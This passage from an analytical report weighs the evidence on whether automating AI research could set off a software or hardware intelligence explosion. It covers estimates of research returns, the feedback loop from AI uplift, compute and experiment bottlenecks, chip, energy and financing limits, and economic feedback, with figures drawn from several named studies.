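Research productivity in the American economy as a whole has fallen 41-fold since the 1930s, mostly because research effort grew 23-fold while economic growth did not rise with it.

These results show only that β is greater than zero, though they are often taken as evidence against an explosion. An explosion requires β to be smaller than λ, and whether it is varies by industry. Chip density grew by about 35 per cent a year while research effort grew by about 7 per cent, which gives an r of about 5. If the chips had done the research themselves, with research effort rising in proportion to their density, progress would have accelerated sharply even though each doubling was harder than the last. For the whole economy, research effort grew by 4.3 per cent a year, so r was about 0.5 if productivity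 grew by 2 per cent a year.

Neither number applies directly to AI. Doubling the efficiency of AI software might double the number of AI researchers that a company can run, but doubling the density of a chip does not double the number of people designing chips. The useful estimates therefore come from software.

### Estimates for AI software

Researchers usually compare how fast the computing power needed for a task has fallen with how fast the research effort behind that improvement has grown. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho did this for chess programs in 2024, and Ho and Parker Whitfill did it for language models and computer vision in 2025. Forethought has published two assessments, the first by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson and the second by Davidson and Thomas Houlden. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares these results with a new estimate.

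| Field | Source | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Computer vision | Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Several fields | Eth and Davidson | none given | 1 to 4 |
| Mainly language models | Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

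Most of the central estimates are above one, and the highest is for language models, the most relevant field. But four of the six ranges run from well below one to above it, so the evidence only weakly favours acceleration.

The estimates also depend on how research effort is measured, and most measure it by the number of people. AI companies have increased the computing power they use for experiments even faster than their staff, so if experiments drove much of the progress, these estimates overstate the researchers' contribution. Tadepalli's central estimate divides efficiency growth of 0.92 by staff growth of 0.86 (both on a logarithmic scale). In a rough check, counting experimental compute as well raises the divisor to about 1.15 and lowers r to 0.8.

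In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden used their estimate of r in a simulation whose other main inputs are the initial speed-up when AI takes over the research and the distance to the limits of software efficiency. After drawing all three at random from wide ranges, they put the chance of at least three years of AI progress in a single year at about 60 per cent, and the chance of ten years in one at about 20 per cent. One commenter on the LessWrong version worried that readers would mistake the formal presentation for strong evidence. This concern is reasonable, because running a simulation many times does not improve the guesses that go into it.

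### Whether today's loop is strong enough

All these estimates describe what would happen after full automation. Cunningham and colleagues ask instead whether AI, as researchers use it now, already helps them enough to sustain an acceleration. They multiply three numbers, and the loop sustains itself if the result exceeds one:

1. The returns to research. They use 1, because both algorithmic efficiency and the inputs to research have roughly tripled each year.
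2. The effect of efficiency on capability. They use 6.5, which means that a doubling of efficiency raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) by about 4.5 points.
3. The effect of capability on research. This is the proportion by which one more ECI point raises research effort, and they have almost no direct evidence for it.

The third number therefore has to be at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 per cent. A doubling of efficiency adds four and a half points, and those points have to make research roughly twice as productive to achieve the next doubling.

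They estimate the actual gain per point from the fourfold uplift in productivity that Anthropic's research staff reported in the company's survey. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any uplift. The sixteenth root of 4 is 1.09, so each point would have raised productivity by about 9 per cent. At that rate the three numbers multiply to about 0.6, which is too low to sustain an acceleration. At 15 per cent per point, the same 16 points would have raised productivity more than ninefold, rather than fourfold.

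Whitfill and Cunningham, who both worked on the paper, call this calibration "very loose" and a first draft. One weakness is that the staff were describing Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points measure the gap to Opus 4.8. If the fourfold gain had come over about ten points, the loop would have met the threshold.

The staff probably overestimated their uplift, so the loop is likely weaker than this calculation suggests. Cunningham and colleagues add that human labour is only one input to research, so total research effort rises by less than staff productivity does. In a wider METR survey, technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Spread over the same 16 points, that would be only 2 to 4 per cent per point, and the loop would have to be roughly three to seven times stronger to sustain itself. This is closer to Naam's estimate that the loop is five to ten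 times too weak.

The conclusion could reverse, because estimates of annual growth in efficiency, for all stages of training together, range from 3.5-fold to tenfold. If efficiency grew tenfold a year while research inputs still tripled, the returns to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7 per cent. The 9 per cent estimate would then exceed the threshold.

Averaging over 16 points may also hide a recent change. If the first eight points raised productivity by only a fifth, and the next eight accounted for the rest of the fourfold gain, each of the later points would have raised productivity by about 16 per cent, just above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

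A second method in their paper suggests why the effect might grow. It multiplies the value of a better model, measured in extra copies of the old one, by the share of research spending used to run AI. Work by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson in 2023 implies that one ECI point is equivalent to having 15 to 30 per cent more copies. If a company spent a tenth of its research budget on running AI, each point would raise research effort by 1.5 to 3 per cent. If it spent the whole budget that way, the increase would be 15 to 30 per cent, which is at or above the threshold.

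No company publishes this share. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the part of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, but it did not give the starting point. The loop could strengthen quickly as companies spend more on AI labour, but only up to a point, because they also have to pay for experiments.

Another reason for doubt is that AI labour may run into diminishing returns sooner than human labour does. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but made almost no further progress once spending reached a few thousand dollars per run. People who had worked on the same problem were still finding improvements at an estimated cost of $2,500 for each 1 per cent gain in speed. METR's curve for the agents comes from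 a single run, so the exact point at which they stalled means little. Still, if agents can find only the easy improvements, running more of them will not help much.

### Why more copies may not be enough

Jones's equation cannot represent that problem because it measures all research labour in a single unit, as if enough weak researchers could always replace a strong one. Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, points out the absurd consequence that some number of first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models.

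Tadepalli's model instead divides research into many tasks and distinguishes two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of these tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much work a chip can do on the tasks AI has taken over. A software intelligence explosion requires both to improve fast enough, and even very rapid progress in one cannot make up for slow progress in the other.

Suppose first that AI becomes far cheaper to run but never learns to do the last tenth of the research. If every task is strictly necessary, Amdahl's law limits research to ten times the speed of people alone, even if they all work on that tenth. If extra work on some tasks can partly make up for too little on others, the limit is higher, about 370 times under Tadepalli's central assumption. The limit rises further only if AI takes over more tasks.

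Suppose that AI learns to do one task after another but never becomes more efficient to run. A company with 1,000 researchers, and chips that can do the work of another 1,000, would never have more than 2,000 researchers' worth of labour. As it automated more tasks, it would have to divide the same chips among them. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth, because they increase the number of AI researchers.

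Each kind of progress has its own version of r. When research effort doubles, the efficiency returns are the number of times efficiency doubles, and the capability returns are the number of times the limit set by human-only tasks doubles. Both have to exceed one.

Tadepalli divides the growth rate of AI efficiency, 0.92, by that of research effort, 0.86, and gets 1.07, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.45 to 2.52. At 1.07, doubling research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the twofold gain needed to offset the growing difficulty of discoveries.

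The capability estimate takes more steps:

1. METR's time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023.
2. Software improvements account for 46 per cent of this growth, according to earlier work by Whitfill and colleagues, and additional training compute accounts for the rest.
3. Judging by how METR's tasks vary in length, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the work that only people could do before.
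4. Combining these figures with the growth in research staff, and with an assumption about how far tasks can substitute for one another, gives capability returns of 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

The third step is the most questionable. It assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none longer. But a researcher may need only a few minutes to decide which experiment to run, and in the tests by Kirgis and colleagues, agents that could work for days still made such decisions badly. The estimate of how task lengths vary also relies on few long tasks, since only 15 of the 96 in the sample took people more than four hours. A less favourable reading of the same data would cut the capability returns to about 1.4, still above one.

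Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each input at random from a range of plausible values. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of them. Capability alone improved fast enough in 37 per cent, efficiency alone in 7 per cent, and neither in the remaining 7 per cent. Tadepalli warns that the 49 per cent is not the probability of an explosion, because the ranges only reflect how widely the published evidence varies. The more reliable finding is that efficiency usually has the lower returns, as it did in 80 per cent of the simulations.

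Efficiency is also the largest source of uncertainty. Knowing its growth rate exactly would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing all five other inputs would remove 24 per cent. No explosion occurred in the fifth of simulations where efficiency grew slowest, but one occurred in 85 per cent of the fifth where it grew fastest.

The growth rate of 0.92 is a weighted average of four widely differing estimates. The most heavily weighted estimate is based on the falling cost of running openly available models at a fixed score on a science test, after allowing for better chips. It has efficiency rising 3.2-fold a year, and would give returns of 1.36 if used alone. Another estimate counts only improvements that work equally well in small and large models. These raised efficiency 2.6-fold in total between 2012 and 2023, which would give returns of about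 0.1 if used alone. AI companies could probably resolve much of this discrepancy, because they know what each of their models costs to run.

### Why the two calibrations differ

Cunningham and colleagues found that the feedback loop was too weak to cause an intelligence explosion. Six weeks later, Tadepalli found that an explosion occurred in about half of the simulations. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because both calculations put the returns to research close to one. They differ mainly in how they treat AI's contribution.

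Cunningham and colleagues measure how much AI has helped so far, while people still do or direct most of the work. Tadepalli's condition concerns where the process ends up if recent trends continue and AI keeps taking over tasks. A loop that is too weak today can become strong enough once people do only a small part of the research. Tadepalli's model doesn't predict when that would happen, and the 49 per cent is not a forecast for any particular year.

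Cunningham and colleagues rely on staff's reports of their own productivity, which may be exaggerated but concern real research. Tadepalli instead infers the share of research that AI can do from the length of the test tasks it can complete. If he is right about capability, each new ECI point should raise research productivity by more than the last. If productivity kept rising by only 9 per cent a point while the time horizon continued to double, that would suggest that success on long test tasks is a poor guide to how much research AI can do.

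Tadepalli's model may also overestimate AI progress because it leaves out experimental compute, a shortage of which could hold AI researchers back however many there were. On the other hand, it may underestimate progress because it treats AI that chooses research directions better than any person only as a gain in efficiency. Such AI might find approaches that no number of ordinary researchers would.

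### A large speed-up even if r is below one

Even if r is below one, full automation could cause a brief explosion of the kind described at the beginning of this report, because a large AI workforce would arrive all at once and diminishing returns would take time to offset the gain.

If r is again 0.7 and full automation makes software progress ten times as fast at first, efficiency would initially double in about 23 days instead of seven and a half months. With λ = 0.6, that speed-up would require about 46 times as much research labour. Each doubling would then take 20 per cent longer than the last, but efficiency would still double nearly eight times in the first year, as much progress as in five years at the old pace. The second year would bring just over three more doublings, equal to two years' progress at the old pace.

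The size of the initial jump matters more here than the exact value of r, but there is little evidence about how large the jump would be. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland argue for a large jump using a thought experiment about a company with fewer researchers and less time but the same total computing power. Chan and colleagues use a similar thought experiment, and the same objection applies to both: today's companies may already have nearly as many researchers as their computing power can support.

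The jump would also be smaller if AI took over the research gradually. By the time AI could do all of it, earlier systems would already have sped it up and found many of the easier improvements. Full automation might still be a tenfold gain over a company with no AI, but the gain over the previous year could be much smaller.

Software progress could also stay faster than it is now for as long as companies kept buying chips. One per cent more chips would run 1 per cent more AI researchers. At r = 0.7, their discoveries would eventually raise efficiency by 0.7 per cent, which would supply 0.7 per cent more researchers, who would raise efficiency by another 0.49 per cent, and so on. In total, the number of AI researchers would rise by 1 ÷ (1 − 0.7), or about 3.3, per cent. If the stock of chips grew as fast as research staff do now, software progress would therefore settle at about 3.3 times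 its present pace, or ten times at r = 0.9.

In *Speed-up calculator*, Davidson uses this kind of reasoning but also allows for computing power growing faster than research staff. He credits Greenblatt with the point that automation would speed up progress even without an explosion. His quick best guess is also that software progress would become 3.3 times as fast. If software accounts for half of AI progress and growth in computing power for the other half, overall progress would be about 2.1 times as fast. The speed-up would be smaller if companies were buying chips more slowly by then.

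A period of rapid progress would therefore not show that r is above one. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches the same conclusion with a different model, which compares how much each improvement helps later research with how fast that research gets harder. More money, chips or human researchers can speed up progress without changing this balance. Conversely, a loop that has just become strong enough to amplify itself may look like ordinary progress for some time.

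Burtsev also shows that measuring one company at a time could miss the change. Suppose each of two companies gets back 70 per cent of what it needs from its own improvements and another 40 per cent from the other's published research and shared tools. Each would get back 110 per cent in total, enough to sustain an acceleration that neither could sustain alone. To detect this, researchers would have to follow improvements from one company to another over several generations of models, and weigh how much each improvement helped against how much harder the next one was to find.

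## Whether computing power holds progress back

Most of the estimates of r in the previous section count researchers but leave out the chips on which they test their ideas. AI companies use a great deal of computing power for these tests. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into final training runs, while the rest went into experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. In a software intelligence explosion, millions of AI researchers would have to share the same chips, so whether it could continue depends on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments.

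### How far labour can replace experiments

Economists call two inputs complements if more of one is of little use without more of the other, and substitutes if one can largely replace the other. They measure this with the elasticity of substitution. Suppose researchers' wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of computing power, and companies respond by using 2 per cent more computing power per researcher. The elasticity is then 2. Inputs are substitutes if their elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

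The table shows how research output changes if labour and experimental compute count equally at the start, AI then multiplies the labour, and the compute stays fixed.

| Increase in labour | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.8 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 times the output | 2.7 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 times | 1.98 | 5.3 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 times | just under 2 | 8.3 | 32 | 266 |
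| Unlimited | 2 | 16 | no limit | no limit |

The first column applies Amdahl's law to a project that spends half its time waiting for experiments. At an elasticity of 0.8, the limit on the speedup is eight times higher, so a small error in measuring the elasticity can change the conclusion.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out when progress on a fixed stock of chips would sustain its own acceleration. If the elasticity is above 1, r must exceed 1, as in the previous section. If it is exactly 1, r must exceed 2 when labour and compute count equally, or 3 when labour accounts for a third of research. None of the central estimates of r reaches 2. If the elasticity is below 1, the acceleration can continue only if discoveries become easier as algorithms improve. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, because a constant number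 of human researchers would then be enough to cause an explosion.

An elasticity below 1 would still allow a brief explosion. If 16 times as much research effort made progress about five times as fast (assuming λ = 0.6, as before), a year's worth of progress would take about ten weeks, until discoveries became harder and progress slowed. If research effort could at most double, progress would be only about 1.5 times as fast.

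### What AI companies' spending suggests

Whitfill and Wu also tried to measure the elasticity. They collected 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. For each, they estimated the number of staff, their pay, the price of renting chips and the computing power used for research. They assumed that companies choose the cheapest mix of staff and compute for their research. Under that assumption, the elasticity is how strongly compute per employee responds when chips become cheaper relative to wages.

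They did this in two ways and got opposite answers. When they measured compute as the total number of operations, the elasticity was 2.58, so labour and compute were strong substitutes. A thousand times as much labour would then multiply output by about 330. When they measured compute as the number of experiments a company could run on models close in size to its largest, the elasticity was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra labour adds nothing without extra experiments.

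The answers differ because the price of computing power fell while the price of a large experiment rose. Companies bought far more computing power per employee as it became cheaper, which looks like substituting it for labor. But their largest models grew so quickly that the cost of an experiment near that size rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on experiments, which suggests they could not do without them.

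Neither estimate is reliable. The first falls to 1.49, with a margin of error that includes 1, when Whitfill and Wu use only data from 2020 onwards. It falls to 0.89 when they calculate the price of compute differently. They describe these results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1, which would make the inputs complements rather than substitutes. The difference may matter less in practice than this suggests, because at 0.89 output in the example above could still rise to more than 300 times its starting level.

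The second estimate has a more basic problem. Whitfill and Wu relied on one press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. This assumes that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, although the second method is supposed to measure how companies respond to changes in that number. The ratio is also in doubt. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used nine times as much computing power for experiments as for final training runs, which is 27 times the ratio that Whitfill and Wu used. The two sources may draw the line between research and training in different places.

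Companies also increased their staff, pay and computing power at the same time, so 27 observations cannot show which change caused which. Nearly all the labour in the data was human. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They suggest that a company could randomly vary the amounts of labour and experimental compute that some of its teams get, then compare the results. A cheaper version would vary the amount of AI labour instead. The cheapest option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

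### Smaller and better experiments

The main reply to the compute objection is that AI researchers would get more out of each experiment. They could think longer about which experiments to run, design them more carefully, and stop the unpromising ones early. They could also run smaller experiments. If researchers can predict the result of a full-sized experiment from one a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand times as many useful experiments on the same chips.

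Whitfill and Wu include this multiplier in their model and point out that a fixed multiplier does not change whether an explosion is possible. To change that, AI would have to keep improving, relative to people, at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones. Its growing skill would then have the same effect as a growing supply of chips. They also respond to Forethought's argument that better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs. They reply that if experiments have to keep up with the largest models, better algorithms do not let a company run more of them, because a model of the new standard takes as much chip time as the old one did.

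Tim Dettmers, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, describes a case in which thought replaced computing power in *My Journey Towards Coding Agents* (2026). He started with a small language model that solved almost none of the problems in SWE-bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software. He read records of AI systems' attempts and noticed that small models often miscopied function names. A program that matched each wrong name to the closest real one raised the model's score to 7 per cent. Further repairs, also without retraining, raised it to 24 per cent, about equal to GPT-4o's score at the time.

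Later, with only 32 chips, his team looked for tasks that needed little compute but would predict results on the full test. In the best one, a model was given a summary of a function and asked to find that function in a large body of code. Models' scores on this task had a correlation of nearly 1 with their scores on SWE-bench. Training on just 500 examples made small models almost as good as the leading models at searching code.

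This shows that careful work can greatly reduce the computing power needed to catch up with the best models. It is weaker evidence about moving ahead of them, because the team generated training data with a larger model that another developer had already trained. Some of the saving therefore depended on computing power that the other developer had used.

### Improvements that pay off only at large scale

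Small experiments are useful only if their results hold for large models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence that the most valuable improvements of the past decade help small models much less than large ones.

An earlier study estimated that better algorithms made the training of language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find out where this gain came from, they removed improvements from a small modern model one at a time and measured how much more computing power it then needed to perform as well. Most of the improvements had saved less than half of the computing power. Together, the changes they tested made training 7.9 times as efficient, compared with the 21.7 times they got by multiplying the individual gains. Even after adding other people's estimates for improvements they had not tested,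 they could explain less than a 100-fold gain in small models.

They then trained LSTMs, the leading design for language before 2017, and transformers, which replaced them, at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with size. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. If the trend held up to the size of training runs in 2023, the advantage would be about 350 times, measured against an early version of the transformer.

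A second improvement also mattered more at large scale. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI recommended spending most additional computing power on larger models. Two years later, DeepMind researchers found that developers should enlarge the model and its training data in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that this correction raised efficiency by another factor of 3.7 by 2023. All the other improvements they count add only a factor of 2.6, the figure behind the lowest efficiency estimate in the previous section. Multiplying all these factors gives about 3,400, which leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained. They suggest that better data and many small improvements might account for it.

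If this is right, part of what researchers have measured as algorithmic progress was the growing benefit of old discoveries as companies trained larger models. On a fixed stock of chips, those discoveries would still help as much as they do now, but their benefit would no longer grow without further research. Estimates of r based on past progress would then be too high for a software intelligence explosion, because they count gains that came from buying chips as the result of research.

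Improvements can also be hard to recognise in small experiments. A method that does no better than its rivals in a small test, or even does worse, might be much better in a full-sized model. AI researchers who relied on small experiments could unknowingly reject an advance as important as the transformer.

Measured progress in efficiency also depends on which algorithm researchers use as the baseline. Suppose developers trained the same improved transformer with more computing power each year. Its efficiency would appear to rise by about 63 per cent a year compared with an LSTM, but would stay at twice that of an ordinary transformer, showing no progress. This dependence on scale also affects Cunningham and colleagues' calculation of the feedback loop. They inferred how much efficiency raises capability from how much training compute does, which is valid only if algorithmic gains are equally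 large at every scale.

There are good reasons for caution about these results. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns), while leading models in 2023 had many billions. A small error in the trend would greatly change the figure of 350. Researchers have also spent years learning how to train large transformers, and the same effort might have made LSTMs scale better. The study ends in 2023, before reasoning models, and does not test changes to training data.

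Progress in matching older models also suggests that large gains are possible without ever-larger training runs. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms reduced the training needed to match GPT-2 (2019) by a factor of 700 by 2026. This is about a 2.5-fold improvement per year, at a fixed level of performance that is very low by current standards. GPT-2 was about 50 times as large as the biggest model in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, so the two results do not contradict each other. But if efficiency can improve this quickly at the scale of GPT-2, a company with today's chips could still make many more such improvements.

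### When the stock of chips grows

So far the supply of chips has been treated as fixed. AI could also help to produce more of them, and the feedback loop would then run through factories as well as software. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, divide the process into three loops, each of which AI might eventually run by itself. The table gives their estimates, which they call very rough.

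| Loop | Work that AI would take over | Main delay | Chance that the loop alone would keep accelerating | Possible gain before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research at AI companies | Months to train a new model | about 50% | about a trillionfold |
| Chip technology | Research at chip designers, chip manufacturers and equipment makers | Months to adapt factories, then many months to produce the chips | about 65% | about a millionfold |
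| Chip production | Building, supplying and running chip factories | Years to build a factory | about 80% | about 100,000-fold with energy captured on Earth |

The loops with the longest delays are also the ones most likely to accelerate eventually. For chip technology, Davidson and colleagues estimate from the industry's history that r is about 5, like the figure for chip density in the previous section. They expect r to be lower if research effort grows without more laboratories and equipment, but probably still high enough for progress to accelerate. In chip production, if robots could build both chip factories and more robots, twice as many robots could build twice as much, and any improvement in their design would make growth accelerate. Shortages of raw materials could weaken this loop, though innovation has usually more than made up for them.

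The delay depends on what kind of improvement AI makes. A factory can start producing a new chip design within weeks. But the new chips make little difference until a company has many of them, and Davidson and colleagues estimated that producing as many new chips as there were existing ones would take about a year. Cunningham and colleagues cite a newer estimate that the world's stock of AI computing power doubles every seven months, which would shorten the wait. Improvements to the manufacturing process take longer. ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the finest patterns on chips, and a better machine can't help until ASML builds it and a factory installs it.

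More companies and countries could also hold up the process if it depended on new chips. A software intelligence explosion could happen inside one American company that already owned its chips. Making better chips would require cooperation from firms in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, and expanding production rapidly would also require mines, power stations and builders.

The loops would probably start in the order shown in the table, because software research happens entirely on computers and robots have been slow to improve. Davidson and colleagues think that software and chip technology together have about a 75 per cent chance of sustaining an acceleration, and all three loops about 90 per cent, if regulation, conflict and other human obstacles do not interfere. Both estimates apply only once AI has taken over the work, including physical work that robots cannot yet do,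 so they are not estimates of the chance of an explosion within any particular number of years.

In one scenario they find fairly plausible, software improves about a thousandfold in a rapid burst and then slows, and faster progress resumes only later, as AI improves chips and increases their number. In another, software progress never accelerates by itself, and overall progress starts at roughly its 2020 to 2024 pace and gradually becomes extremely fast. A shortage of computing power would then delay an explosion by years without preventing it.

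### Distant physical limits and nearer engineering limits

Physics sets a minimum for the energy a computer uses. In ordinary computing, erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, a minimum called the Landauer limit. An H100, the Nvidia chip used as a standard unit earlier, draws up to 700 watts and can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, or roughly 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation. That is about 240 million times the minimum for erasing one bit, but a single arithmetic operation erases many bits. If it erases a thousand, the H100 uses about 240,000 times the minimum.

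This is of the same order as the millionfold improvement that Davidson and colleagues think possible. Some researchers hope to go further with reversible computing, which avoids the limit by not erasing information. The laws of physics therefore allow a very large intelligence explosion.

But nobody knows how to build chips that come close to the Landauer limit. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the efficiency of chips made the current way could improve only about a hundredfold. If efficiency doubled every two years, that gain would take about 13 years. If AI sped up progress, chips could reach that ceiling much sooner, and further gains would then require a fundamentally different technology and probably new factories.

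Some engineering limits are already slowing improvements in chips. In *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI*, a set of slides from January 2026, the Stanford computer scientist John Hennessy shows that the time between generations of chip technology is increasing. The industry kept a shared roadmap for 25 years but ended it about ten years ago because the targets had become too hard to meet. He also estimates that AI's demand for computing power grows fourfold a year, about twice as fast as graphics processors (GPUs, the chips most AI runs on) improve.

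If better chips supply only half of that growth rate, the number of chips has to double every year to supply the rest. This would soon take enormous amounts of money. An industry that spent 1 per cent of a country's economic output on chips, and doubled its spending every year, would need the country's entire output within seven years. According to Cunningham and colleagues, AI companies currently fund most of their spending with outside investment rather than revenue. The number of chips they can buy therefore depends on how much investors expect AI to earn, and a loss of confidence could slow the expansion before any technical limit does.

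Electricity is another constraint. By the Epoch AI figures given earlier, OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s. At 700 watts each, they would draw about 770 megawatts, not counting cooling, which is close to the output of a large nuclear reactor. If this stock grew 3.3-fold a year, the rate that Cunningham and colleagues cite for AI chips in general, it would need about 28 gigawatts after three years, not far below the average electricity demand of the United Kingdom. Chips twice as efficient would halve this figure, but at that rate of growth they would delay reaching 28 gigawatts by only about seven months.

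These constraints matter most if software progress peters out when the stock of chips is fixed, because an explosion would then have to wait for money, power stations and factories. Companies have also relied on rapidly growing computing power to improve their models, so if these constraints slowed that growth, AI might take longer to become able to fully automate the research.

### The hardware case against general AI

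Dettmers thinks that hardware limits will prevent artificial general intelligence, and so presumably an intelligence explosion too. The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026) sets his essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen* against a reply by Dan Fu, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego. Dettmers argues that physical realities constrain progress, particularly the movement of data in and out of memory. Computers usually keep memory separate from the processor, so the processor often has to wait for data, a problem known as the von Neumann bottleneck.

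A rough calculation shows how much memory speed can limit a processor. Suppose a language model has 50 billion parameters, each taking up one byte. To produce one token, an H100 has to read all of them from memory, which takes about 15 milliseconds at its maximum rate of 3.35 trillion bytes a second. The arithmetic takes only about 0.1 milliseconds. The processor would be idle more than 99 per cent of the time, so making it faster would barely reduce the time per token.

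AI companies reduce the waste by answering many requests at once, so the processor uses each parameter many times after reading it. Many AIs doing research could share a chip in the same way. But sharing doesn't make any one of them think faster, and the gain is limited because each request also needs its own data. Hennessy similarly says of chips in general that running many tasks in parallel can hide the delay in fetching data but can't overcome a limit on how much data the memory can deliver per second.

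Another way around the bottleneck is to store each parameter with fewer bits, so that there is less data to move. Dettmers, who became known for methods of doing this, later left the field, partly because he thought that this and other efficiency research had reached diminishing returns. He has seen such gains run out in his own work, but one researcher's judgement about the field in 2024 cannot show that AI would find no more.

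Fu replies that the limits matter less while developers are vastly underusing current chips. He argues that designing software and hardware together will bring the next tenfold improvement (Together AI, *Research POV*, 2025). Fu is a vice-president at Together AI, which sells computing power and has a commercial interest in showing that software can get more out of it. His claim is plausible, though, because writing fast code for a particular chip is the kind of work AI already does well.

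The two arguments are compatible. Dettmers describes where improvement must eventually stop, and Fu describes how far away that point is. A tenfold gain is a little over three doublings of efficiency, or about two years of progress at the recent rate. That would be enough for a brief explosion if AI achieved it in a few months, but the gain can happen only once. To refute the idea of an explosion, Dettmers would have to show that current chips cannot run AI systems able to do AI research, however good the software. The human brain is evidence against any general claim of this kind, since it does such research on about 20 watts, though it is built very differently from a chip.

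### How AI could pay for more chips

Hardware limits would be easier to overcome if AI earned enough to pay for more hardware. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models two kinds of feedback. The technological kind runs between fields of research, as when better software helps engineers design chips and better chips help researchers improve software. In the economic kind, AI raises output and some of the additional output pays for more research. In the model, growth becomes explosive if both kinds together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, even when neither would be enough by itself.

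Cunningham and colleagues use the same approach, which makes it possible to estimate how much the economic loop would have to contribute. In the previous section, the strength of their software loop was about 0.6, but it needed to exceed 1. In the economic loop, better AI brings a company more money, which buys more chips for training, which make the next AI system better. This loop would supply the missing 0.4 if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised the company's spending on chips by about 6 per cent (0.4 ÷ 6.5).

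AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year while the index has risen by about 15 points a year, so revenue has grown by 7.6 per cent for each point. By this measure the two loops together would already be strong enough to sustain an acceleration. This probably overstates their strength. The 0.6 may be too high, for the reasons given in the previous section, and revenue also grows for reasons other than better models, such as customers finding new uses for the ones they have. The calculation also assumes that companies can buy more chips without driving up the price. If the loops were this strong, the index should have started to rise faster, but so far it has climbed steadily.

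The effect on the whole economy is much smaller. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, in which nine in ten said AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise their firms' output by 0.8 per cent over the next three years. An AI company can grow much faster than its customers for a while by taking a larger share of their spending. Once its chips cost a noticeable share of national output, it can keep growing at that pace only if the economy also grows much faster.

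Davidson, Halperin and colleagues ran a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress. Under the favourable assumptions that AI does all software research and that automation in other sectors reaches 5 per cent, the model produces a singularity, meaning growth without limit by a definite date, within six years. The small amount of automation elsewhere matters because it lets progress in software speed up other research and raise the output that funds that research.

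The simulation assumes that AI has already taken over software research, so the six years are not a forecast of when an explosion will happen. Construction times also make such rapid growth harder to achieve than the assumptions suggest. If a chip factory took three years to build, only two rounds of construction would fit into six years, so much of the early growth would have to come from software and from better chips made in existing factories. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues find that their result holds despite bottlenecks as long as AI takes over further tasks quickly enough. Narayanan and Kapoor would dispute that this condition will be met, since they expect AI to take decades to spread through the rest of the economy.

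## How quickly one AI generation can build the next

An improvement in AI speeds up later research only once researchers can use it. A better training method doesn't help until a company has trained a model with it and put that model to work. Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, calls the time each round of improvement takes the generation time, a term he borrows from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. In the Chicago reactor described at the start, delayed neutrons lengthened the generation time, which kept the reaction slow enough to control.

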